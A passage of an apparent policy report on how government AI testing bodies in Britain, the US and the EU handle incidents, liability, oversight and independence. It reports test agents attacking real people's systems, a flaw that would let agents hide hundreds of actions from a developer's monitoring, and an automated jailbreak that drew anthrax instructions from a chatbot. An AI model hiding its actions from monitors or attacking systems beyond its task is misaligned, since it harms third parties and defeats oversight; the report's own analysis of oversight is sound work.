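The second practice would fill the largest gap in AISI's public rules. It calls for a structured risk assessment before a run, which should start or restart only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs to limit paperwork. But a government body should renew the assessment whenever it tests a more capable model, because AISI's mistake was to rely on an old judgement for too long.

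The fourth practice is needed because a testing body that installs a monitor and assumes it works could miss the next incident. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood, in their work at OpenAI, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring.

The fifth practice includes keeping the agent's reasoning, for which a government tester depends on the developer. The summaries AISI received may be less faithful than the full reasoning, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent knew it was attacking a real person. Voluntary agreements could solve this by requiring the developer to preserve the full record after an incident and show it to the testers.

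The ninth practice is for organisations to meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share details of an incident with CAISSI and the NSA. If CAISSI caused the incident, it would be reporting partly to itself. The NSA could provide a second opinion. The practices also recommend independent outside auditors, but CAISSI could decline an audit.

The Mitiga executive objects that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that run agents and gave little help to those the agents attack. The eighth practice partly addresses this objection, because it calls for notifying affected parties and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. But a company that isn't notified still needs its own way to detect an agent. NIST plans further guidance that may help. It may divide its main incident-response guide into one part on attacks against AI systems and another on harm from their misuse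 or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Checking the results

AISI's faulty prompts could also have distorted its measurements. In a hypothetical test, a model attempts a challenge 50 times, but a mistake makes ten of the attempts impossible. If the model succeeds 20 times, it scores 40% over all the attempts but 50% over the 40 fair ones. An error of that size could make a model seem to be below a danger threshold that it has crossed. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it in the intended way.

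Outsiders can examine some of AISI's tools, because in 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to build and run many of its evaluations. But the public has to trust AISI's own checks on confidential tests of unreleased models, since outsiders cannot repeat them. These checks include reading transcripts to see whether a model failed because the task was hard or because the software broke.

Classified tests are even harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, argues that no outside party with the expertise to catch errors is checking the cyber benchmarks under Trump's June order. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which work for the government and can employ people with security clearances. This would be a sensible compromise because these reviewers could examine secret questions without publishing them, though they would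 need to be free to tell the NSA that its test was wrong.

### The tester's own legal exposure

A testing body may be legally responsible for what its agents do. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal issue in incidents like these. GitHub could have sued for breach of its terms over the July test, but it would probably have recovered little because there is no evidence of serious loss. The law firm also mentions American laws on unauthorised access, mainly in connection with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

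In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent cannot commit the offence, because it is not a legal person. AISI's staff did not anticipate that the agents would target real people, so a prosecution over the July test looks very unlikely. Prosecutors would find it easier to prove knowledge if staff saw an agent attacking a real system and let it continue. Individual civil servants can be prosecuted, although the state is generally immune.

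Someone who suffered a loss could sue the government for negligence without proving that anyone knew of the attack. The claimant would have to show that AISI owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused the loss. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July would help show that the danger was foreseeable. AISI would find it much harder to defend a claim over a similar accident today, because it has published a list of what went wrong.

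CAISSI's staff would be subject to the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which an offence also requires intentional access. The act exempts authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activities by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. CAISSI is neither kind of agency, so the exemption would not cover an ordinary evaluation. If Congress wants the center to test agents on the live internet, it should specify what the center may do and who pays if a test harms someone.

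### Authorised testing for child sexual abuse material

Some tests can break the law without an agent acting outside the laboratory. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to create an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. A tester who asks a model for such an image to see whether it refuses could therefore commit an offence if the model produces one. The act has exceptions for investigating crime and for necessary work by the intelligence agencies, but it does not mention AI testers. This is awkward for AISI, whose remit includes child sexual abuse.

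In November 2025 the government proposed a solution in the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in 2026. The Act lets ministers make regulations under which authorised people can test models without committing these offences. The government expected AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to take part. It also wanted the scheme to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and promised expert advice on preventing leaks and protecting researchers' wellbeing.

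The act authorises testing only through regulations that ministers must first make, and AISI's staff gain protection only if those regulations are in force and cover them. Until then, staff can examine a model's training data controls and filters, or test whether it refuses related requests that would not produce an illegal image. These methods give indirect evidence about the safeguard, but staff still cannot safely test a request that would produce an illegal image.

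## Who checks the testing body

AISI chose its own reviewer after the July accident, and CAISSI can decline an outside audit under the October practices. Other public bodies can examine the testing bodies without their agreement. Most of them can demand an explanation but cannot change a decision, and few have looked closely at how governments test AI.

### Who oversees AISI

The minister responsible for AISI has the most power over it. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and has no charter, so the minister can ask to see its work, change its priorities or close it. Ministers have less say over who runs it, because the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through open competition. The minister must also answer to Parliament for what AISI does, as Peter Kyle did when he explained its new name in 2025.

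The Cabinet Office's most senior official, the permanent secretary, is its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister wants to spend money improperly or wastefully, the accounting officer should object and ask for a written instruction. The minister can insist, but the instruction goes to the National Audit Office and normally becomes public. This process covers AISI's spending rather than its science, so an accounting officer could question an expensive computing contract but would rarely have grounds to object if a minister told AISI to stop studying fraud.

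Select committees of MPs or peers can call for witnesses and documents, but they can do little to force the government to comply. Civil servants who appear before them speak for their minister and do not give personal opinions. Even so, committees have done more than AISI's other outside overseers. The public learned that AISI had not seen Mythos 5.1 before release because AISI's director told one of these committees. The two committee reports of autumn 2026 mainly concerned the powers the government should have over AI companies, and neither was an audit of whether AISI's tests are sound.

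The National Audit Office (NAO) would be better placed to check AISI's work. It has a legal right to government records and can judge whether a programme uses its money economically and effectively, although it is not allowed to question the merits of the policy. Its auditors could check how often AISI repeats its tests, or how often developers fix the flaws it finds. The Commons Public Accounts Committee could then question the permanent secretary about the results. The NAO reported on the government's own use of AI in 2024 but appears to have published no study of AISI.

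The Information Commissioner can order the Cabinet Office to release records that it has wrongly withheld, and the High Court can punish a department that disobeys. A cabinet minister can override the order in some cases. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may have made this check more important, because in 2022 a Commons committee criticised the department's handling of information requests. The commissioner does not seem to have ordered the release of any AISI test results.

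Through judicial review, judges can overturn a government decision that is unlawful, irrational or unfair. A claimant must apply promptly and within three months. A developer might use it to challenge a damaging report that AISI published without first asking for the developer's comments. In the Pergamon Press case of 1970, the Court of Appeal held that government inspectors had to treat a company's directors fairly even though the inspectors could only report their findings, because a report can ruin a reputation. Those inspectors had statutory powers and AISI has none, so a court might not apply the ruling to AISI. AISI can largely avoid such a challenge by showing developers a draft before it publishes.

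### Who oversees the American center

Congressional committees can hold hearings, subpoena documents and witnesses, and attach conditions to CAISI's funding. The majority party controls most of these tools. The members who asked in the summer of 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing assessments sent only letters, which officials could ignore.

Democrats will control both houses from January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the center's mission has changed since its two renamings, what tests it now runs, and whether changes in leadership and staff have reduced its capacity and independence.

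Subpoenas may not get congressional committees all the answers. If an official refuses to comply, Congress can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it normally declines when the president has claimed executive privilege. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can take years. Committees might learn more from former officials or from the developers. But Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with it on those requests, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *Napoli Departs NNSA To Lead Louisiana Tech*. Several AI developers are federal contractors, although it is unclear whether the instruction covers their voluntary tests.

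The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue to get them. It usually starts an audit when a committee asks for one or a law requires it, so the new majority could order a study of the center early next year. The head of an audited agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about the GAO's recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

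The Commerce Department's inspector general works inside the department and reports to both the secretary and Congress. The inspector general can read the department's records, subpoena documents from companies and receive confidential complaints. A tester who thought a superior had softened a finding could complain without going to the press, but the inspector general cannot restore the original finding. The president can dismiss inspectors general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen from various agencies without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

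Neither the GAO nor the inspector general appears to have published an audit of the center's evaluations.

### Whether a developer could challenge a test in an American court

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review a "final agency action". The Supreme Court set a two-part test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine someone's rights or duties or have other legal consequences. A completed evaluation under a voluntary agreement passes the first part but probably fails the second, because it does not legally require anyone to do anything.

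The closest precedent is a tobacco case. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a trial judge struck down much of the report. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 2002, holding that the report was not an action that courts could review, even though it had persuaded others to restrict smoking. The law under which the EPA produced the report had denied it regulatory authority, as H.R. 9363 would deny it to the center's director.

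A developer that lost customers after a bad report from CAISSI would therefore probably have no case under the act. It could not sue the government for libel either, because Congress has kept the government's immunity from such claims. This leaves CAISSI free to publish unwelcome results, but a developer may have no legal remedy for a careless test.

The developer would have a better chance in court if another agency acted on the result, for example by excluding the model from federal contracts. A court could then review that decision and examine the test as evidence for it. Export controls are an exception, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from this kind of review. Someone challenging a letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic must argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

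A court is even less likely to order more testing. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific step the law requires, but cannot supervise how well it carries out a broad duty. A court might therefore enforce H.R. 9363's 180-day deadline for defining the systems the center covers, but probably not the bill's general duty to conduct evaluations. Whoever sued would also have to show that the failure to test had harmed them.

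### Who oversees the AI Office

The European Parliament can question commissioners, examine how the Commission has spent its budget and dismiss the whole Commission. Dismissal requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. The Parliament cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office, and dismissing the Commission would be far too drastic a response to a dispute over one evaluation. Two parliamentary committees have a joint working group that follows how the Commission applies the AI Act. The group gives members a regular chance to ask questions but no power over individual cases.

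The European Ombudsman investigates complaints that an EU institution has acted badly, for instance through delay, needless secrecy or a conflict of interest. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and recommend a remedy, which the Commission may reject. An outside researcher who thought the Commission's AI Office had hired a biased evaluator could complain to the Ombudsman without showing a personal loss.

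The European Court of Auditors can check whether the AI Office spends its money legally and well. In a 2024 report, the court criticised the EU's AI policy for poor coordination and weak investment, but the office did not yet have enforcement powers.

The EU's courts can overturn the Commission's binding decisions, including those on access and fines, but they will not normally review the preliminary steps that lead to a decision. In 1981 the Court of Justice refused to hear IBM's challenge to the Commission's preliminary charges against it, because the charges did not yet bind the company. The courts would probably also refuse to hear a developer's challenge to a critical evaluation report if the AI Office had not yet acted on it.

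The court can also make the Commission pay for damage it causes. In 1985 it held the Commission partly liable to Stanley Adams, who had secretly given the Commission documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had let the company work out that he was the source. A whistleblower from an AI company could rely on that judgment, but only after being harmed.

None of these overseers makes the AI Office independent of the Commission. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. It could therefore have reasons, unrelated to the model itself, to avoid confronting an American developer.

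### A year of changing directors at the American center

The American center has changed leaders repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. The Associated Press reports that the department hired and fired him within days, and Transformer reports that the White House removed him on his fourth day. A department official gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

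MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. If the Post is right, the White House removed the head of a testing body because of his ties to a company it disliked. Burns's past employment raised a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep an official out of tests of a former employer's models.

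His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department's statement on Fall's selection, which Mitchell quotes, mentioned no time limit.

Arvind Raman became acting director of the center. He had been sworn in as director of NIST only on 30 June, and NIST (2026) describes him as a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. The department told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center still had none.

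### The reporting line to the White House

Former officials described to the Associated Press an informal reporting line to a White House office, which is consistent with a more detailed report from October. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director.

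A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would put the invitation in about April, when Burns was removed, and well before Cairncross and others told the center to stop publishing its assessments. Lutnick may therefore have given up some control voluntarily, although this account comes from his own department.

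The White House has explained the plan only through an unnamed official, who said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The White House's November statement to the Associated Press was only about American leadership and Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

#### The fear of politicisation

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might be politicising decisions about serious matters such as bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Amos Toh of the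 Brennan Center sees the appointment as part of a wider pattern. Toh thinks treating safety as a national security matter justifies secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

The center could face pressure from AI developers as well as from the White House. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that the center calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, rather than an independent evaluator. If the White House wanted to please a developer, a center that depended on both would have little reason to resist.

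#### The hope of greater influence

Others, whom the Associated Press does not name, argue that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable dispute supports their argument, because the center's findings might have had more influence if its leaders had worked closer to the president.

Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. These connections help AISI's findings reach decision-makers. They also give AISI staff reasons not to embarrass the government, and Britain has no rule that would protect them if they did.

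The critics and the optimists could both be right, because an adviser in the White House can make sure that the president hears about a dangerous model, but the public has less reason to trust what that adviser publishes about it. Unlike CAISI, AISI has kept publishing, so outsiders can at least look for signs of political influence. If CAISI is going to work closely with the White House, Congress should insist that it resume publishing.

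### Whether a charter could protect the director

The U.S. Supreme Court's six-to-three decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 made one possible remedy much harder to defend, a law that stops the president or secretary from dismissing the center's director without good cause. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service was inconsistent with his priorities. The statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court held that this limit was unconstitutional and that the president must be free to remove anyone within his "general administrative control".

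The majority argued that letting the president dismiss officials at will makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame when officials use power badly. It added that officials protected from the president often become more dependent on Congress. The argument is weaker for a body whose results are secret, because voters would not know to blame the president if officials hid evidence that a model was dangerous.

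The ruling may not cover the center, partly because the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, whereas the center tests models with their developers' consent. The court acknowledged that not every office carries executive power, and it cited an earlier decision that treated investigating and informing differently from enforcing the law. Only five justices joined this part of the opinion, and they did not define the limits.

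The second reason is the director's rank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The secretary would appoint the center's director, who would probably be an inferior officer if the post has enough authority to count as an office. Older decisions let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put those decisions in doubt.

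A clause allowing the secretary to dismiss the center's director only for stated reasons might survive in court. But the center advises on national security and belongs to a department that the president controls, so a judge could easily strike the clause down. Congress should not make it the main safeguard.

Under *Slaughter*, making the testing center a regulator would also weaken the case for protecting its director from dismissal, because the more power the center has to order companies to do things, the more clearly it exercises executive power. Congress could avoid this problem by putting a testing body in the legislative branch, like the GAO. That body would be better protected from the president, but it would depend on Congress and could have more trouble getting classified information from the NSA.

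Britain's Parliament faces no such constitutional obstacle. In 2011 it put the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, into law and gave the Commons Treasury Committee a veto over appointing and dismissing the office's chair. A charter for AISI could give a committee the same veto over its director. The government would then need MPs' agreement to replace a director who had published an unwelcome finding.

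### Other safeguards and the House bill

H.R. 9363 contains few protections for the center's independence. The events of 2026 are a useful test of what each safeguard might have changed:

| Safeguard | In the House bill? | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified director | Yes | Little; Burns and Fall would probably both have qualified |
| Fixed term | No | Fall's early departure would have been harder to explain as planned |
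| Limits on removal | No | The department would have needed a lawful reason to dismiss Burns |
| Senate confirmation | No | The White House would have had to vet Burns before nominating him |
| Outside board | No | Its members could have objected publicly to the halt in publication |
| Right to publish | Yes, if the director chooses | A determined director could have published, at the risk of dismissal |
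| Direct line to the White House | Yes | The center's findings on Fable might have carried more weight |
| Direct line to Congress | No | Congress could have learned of the halt from the center |

The June draft by the U.S. House of Representatives lets the secretary decide whether a director is qualified. A more precise clause could require expertise in testing AI and state how long a developer's former employee must wait before taking the post. Such a rule might also have excluded Burns, but he would have known about it before he accepted the job.

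A fixed term would be lawful if the president could still end it early. In a footnote, the Supreme Court describes James Madison's 1789 proposal for a Treasury official who would serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". A five-year term of this kind would lead people to expect the director to stay through an election, and an early dismissal would be more likely to attract questions. It would not protect the director from a hostile president.

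The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require Senate confirmation even for inferior officers. Before approving a nominee, senators could then ask about publishing results. Confirmation would delay the appointment, which is a problem for a center that has already spent months under an acting director. Congress could also require several members of a board to approve the center's decisions, but there is little time to assemble them when a system is tested before launch.

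An outside board would be more useful as an adviser than as a manager, but recent experience suggests that its members would not be secure from dismissal. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the entire National Science Board in April 2026, although a statute requires the board to exist. The board oversees the National Science Foundation, which funds research. According to AIP, the White House justified the dismissals with a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that a Senate-confirmed superior must be able to review the decisions of inferior officers. One dismissed member replied that the board had known about the ruling and taken steps to comply. A purely advisory board would avoid this legal argument, but a president could still dismiss its members.

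The bill's direct reporting line would not protect the center's independence. The June draft lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. Kratsios runs the science office, so the draft would give a permanent legal basis to part of the informal arrangement that critics now fear. Direct reporting would help the center influence decisions, but Congress would still hear only what the secretary chose to tell it.

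Congress has written a better clause for the tax authority, which requires the National Taxpayer Advocate, a Treasury appointee, to send reports on taxpayers' problems directly to congressional committees without prior review by anyone in the Treasury or the White House budget office. The center could report in the same way on how many models it has tested, how many findings it has withheld and who asked it to withhold them. Presidents have objected to direct reporting as an intrusion on their control of the executive branch, and *Slaughter* may encourage them. Still, this is probably the most valuable clause missing from the bill, because it would help Congress notice when the other safeguards had failed.

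### A clearinghouse for outside evaluators

*Slaughter* has led some reformers to propose testers outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that the ruling, together with a 2024 decision that reduced courts' deference to agencies, will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. It proposes that private firms do the auditing under the supervision of a new federal clearinghouse.

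The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and help new firms enter the market, using voluntary fees from AI companies. It would also assign auditors to developers, so auditors would not depend on the developers they examine for their next job and would have much less temptation to please them.

The memo compares this with the auditing of public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board. The clearinghouse would go further, because public companies still choose their own auditors. Congress considered a similar idea after the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies had given high ratings to bad investments for the banks that paid them. The Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new investments, but the final law only required the financial regulator to study the idea, and the regulator did not adopt it.

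The clearinghouse could make findings harder to suppress, because a president can dismiss a director but not the staff of several private firms. However, the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so a president could replace its leaders, and the new leaders could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or give difficult cases to friendlier firms. Publishing the rules for assigning auditors, and choosing some auditors by lot, would make such favouritism easier to spot.

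The voluntary fees are a more immediate weakness. A developer that dislikes the system could refuse to join, and the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. There may also be too few good auditors. If only four firms could test for biological risks and two had recently worked for the developer, the clearinghouse could choose from only the other two.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead have an independent nonprofit administer a fund for assessors, who would need good security and experience in finding flaws. A president would then have no direct control over the money. But the nonprofit would have no legal power over developers, and it would take advice from the industry whose products its assessors examined. Neither plan would replace CAISI for classified tests, so the center's independence would still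 matter most for the weapons risks that the public is least able to check.

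## How testing bodies differ from intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies investigated secret weapons programmes long before anyone tested AI models for the same purpose. The law allows these agencies to take information that its owner refuses to share, so legislators have made them subject to oversight by judges, tribunals and committees, which AISI and CAISI do not have. The clearest comparisons are British and American, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the EU has no intelligence agency with similar powers.

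### Purpose and legal basis

GCHQ and the NSA, the British and American signals intelligence agencies, began without a statute, as AISI and CAISI did. British ministers set up GCHQ's predecessor in 1919, and President Truman created the NSA with a secret memorandum in 1952. In 1984, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the Malone case that Britain's telephone tapping violated the right to privacy because the law set no clear limits on it. Parliament gave GCHQ a charter only in 1994. A government can ask a company for access without an act of Parliament, but it needs clear legal authority to intrude on someone who has not agreed. This difference probably best explains why GCHQ has a charter and AISI does not.

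Only Parliament can add to the purposes for which GCHQ may use its powers, but a minister can change AISI's priorities with a statement, as Peter Kyle did in 2025. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* allows GCHQ to monitor or interfere with signals and the equipment that produces them. GCHQ may do this only for national security, for Britain's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. Its director must ensure that it obtains and discloses no more information than its work requires and does nothing to help a British political party.

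In the United States, the National Security Act of 1947 set up the CIA and now defines which agencies make up the intelligence community. The definition includes the NSA but no part of the Commerce Department, so it excludes CAISI. The act lets the president add other parts of the government, so a president could make CAISI an intelligence body without a vote in Congress. Foreign developers would then have even less reason to cooperate with it.

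Intelligence agencies usually collect information without the target's knowledge, or legally require a telephone or internet company to help them. They seldom send the target a formal demand, and the National Security Act denies the CIA the power to issue subpoenas. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, tells an AI provider what it wants and why, and the provider can object.

### Who must approve an intrusion

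GCHQ staff working in Britain generally need a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to hack a computer for information, even one abroad. A senior minister, normally the foreign secretary, must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and must consider whether GCHQ could get the information in a less intrusive way. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. An ordinary warrant lasts six months unless the minister and a commissioner renew it.

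The American rules depend more on where the target is. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires an agency to get an order from a special court before it taps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702 of the act, which Congress has always passed for only a few years at a time, lets the NSA make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners it targets abroad. The court approves the general rules and subjects each year, but not each target.

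The NSA does most of its other spying on foreigners abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. No judge has to approve the target, and the rules that the attorney general approves mainly protect Americans whose information the NSA picks up. A later president can rewrite the order. Hacking the same foreign company could therefore require a judge's approval in Britain but not in the United States.

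Neither testing body can use any of these powers. The Investigatory Powers Act lists the officials who may receive a hacking warrant, and AISI's director is not among them. Parliament would have to change the law before a minister could have AISI break into a developer's computers.

### Secrecy, redress and oversight

A developer knows that AISI is testing its unreleased model because it gave AISI access, and it can end that access if it objects to how the testers behave. GCHQ's targets normally never find out about the surveillance, so they cannot object to it and other people have to check it for them.

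The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose inspectors examine how the British intelligence agencies used their warrants. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who think an agency has spied on them unlawfully. It can examine secret evidence, cancel a warrant, order an agency to destroy records and award compensation. If a complaint fails, the tribunal tells the person only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they do not learn whether the agency was watching them.

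Foreigners have gained somewhat better access to redress in Britain. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that two people living outside Britain could rely on their right to privacy against interception carried out in Britain. A foreigner whom the NSA targets abroad has fewer options. President Biden's 2022 executive order created a review court for complaints from people in approved countries, but a Chinese developer could not use it, and a president can revoke the order.

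Parliament oversees the intelligence agencies mainly through the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. They may examine the spending, policies and operations of GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6.

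The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has limited power to examine operations. It may look into an operation that has ended if the prime minister agrees that it is of significant national interest. Otherwise, it may do so only if the prime minister asks it to or an agency or department volunteers the information. The prime minister can also remove material from the committee's reports if publishing it would harm the agencies' work. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) marks each deletion with three asterisks, so readers can see where text is missing. AISI could easily do the same in its own reports.

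In the United States, the National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no similar duty to any committee.

### A foreign developer that refuses access

Suppose a company in a country allied with neither Britain nor the United States has trained a powerful chemistry model. It keeps the weights on its own servers, has refused requests from both AISI and CAISI, and plans to launch in two months. Officials have received a credible report that the model can help someone design a nerve agent, and they want to know whether this is true.

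#### What AISI and GCHQ may do

AISI may read the company's research papers, question scientists who have used the model lawfully, and test any earlier models the company has published. It has done similar work before. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI testers used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for producing anthrax. If the company's previous model already helped with nerve agents, the new one probably would too, but a reassuring result from the old model would be weak evidence that the new one is safe.

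AISI may not use a stolen password to reach a developer's unreleased model, because this would be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. If one of the developer's employees sent AISI a copy of the weights, AISI's lawyers would first have to work out whether it could keep and run them.

GCHQ could apply for a warrant to hack the company's servers or read its employees' messages, because preventing the spread of chemical weapons clearly falls within national security. The foreign secretary would still have to consider less intrusive methods, so AISI's work would affect whether the warrant was lawful. If AISI could answer the question by testing a published model, GCHQ would find it much harder to justify breaking into the company. A failed attempt by AISI would strengthen GCHQ's application.

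The amount GCHQ takes also has to be proportionate. The company's own safety tests might answer the question in a few pages, whereas the weights could fill hundreds of gigabytes or more and would be harder to copy unnoticed. MI6 could try to recruit an employee instead. Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act lets a minister authorise acts abroad for which the agency's officers would otherwise be liable under British law.

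#### What CAISSI and the NSA may do

CAISSI could do much the same as AISI, and it could run a classified evaluation if someone lawfully supplied the model. The U.S. House bill to charter it would also have its director assess any "malign foreign activity" resulting from AI, but would not give the director a way to obtain a model that its developer was keeping secret.

The NSA could hack the company's foreign servers under Executive Order 12333. If the employees used an American email service, the NSA might also use section 702, since weapons proliferation is one of the subjects the court has approved. It would need an individual court order to target an American who worked for the company.

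Biden's 2022 order forbids intelligence agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. The NSA could steal a foreign company's model to investigate a weapons threat, but officials would have to be careful about giving it to CAISI, which works closely with the company's American competitors. An evaluator who learned an efficient training method from the stolen model might later take a job with one of those competitors.

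| Body | Main lawful options | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test published models; ask for access; analyse lawfully supplied material | AISI's managers or its minister | Select committees, National Audit Office |
| GCHQ | Hack servers; intercept messages | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Tribunal, ISC |
| CAISSI | Test published models; ask for access; run classified evaluations | Commerce Department officials | Inspector general, congressional committees and audit office |
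| NSA | Collect abroad; make American companies assist | Executive officials; the FISA court for section 702 rules | NSA inspector general, Justice Department, intelligence committees |

#### If the agencies and the testers work together

GCHQ might obtain the model and ask AISI's specialists to test it on GCHQ's computers. British law allows this, but GCHQ must give the material to as few people as necessary, and anyone who discloses it without authority can be prosecuted. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner could check how GCHQ obtained and shared the model.

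It is less clear who would check whether AISI's test was sound. The commissioner reviews the use of investigatory powers, not the chemistry. The ISC could ask GCHQ about the operation after it ended, but the committee does not oversee AISI. A select committee might never learn that the test took place. If AISI's staff misread the results, ministers could impose sanctions on the company because of a mistake that neither the company nor Parliament had a chance to correct.

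### AISI's security partners

AISI's ties to the security agencies became more formal in February 2025, when Kyle changed its name. In a statement to the UK Parliament, he named its partners as the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the "national security community". AISI also set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI.

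Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial tests under the defence partnership could clear unsafe systems for military use, though she welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate the risks of military AI (AI Now Institute, 2025). A defence ministry that has already decided to buy a model has a reason to want a favourable test. Khlaaf wants evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships, which is difficult for AISI because it depends on those partnerships for access.

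AISI's leadership has also overlapped with GCHQ's. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to be AISI's interim director in 2025, which Transformer interpreted as confirming AISI's focus on national security (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 the government chose Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser who had helped establish AISI, as the institute's director, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A developer could reasonably ask which of its secrets Beaumont had seen at AISI and what rules apply to them now, though his return is not evidence of impropriety.

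Developers have a more general reason to ask what AISI shares. GCHQ protects British computer systems, but it also exploits weaknesses in other people's. When it finds a flaw in ordinary software, it uses a process it published in 2018 to decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for intelligence work. AISI appears to have published no similar rule for flaws it finds in AI models with GCHQ's help. If GCHQ persuaded AISI to keep a jailbreak secret because a hostile government used the same model, the developer would unknowingly leave its other customers exposed. A public promise to report flaws to developers, with narrow exceptions approved by a minister, would make cooperation with AISI less risky.

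#### An advisory body inside GCHQ

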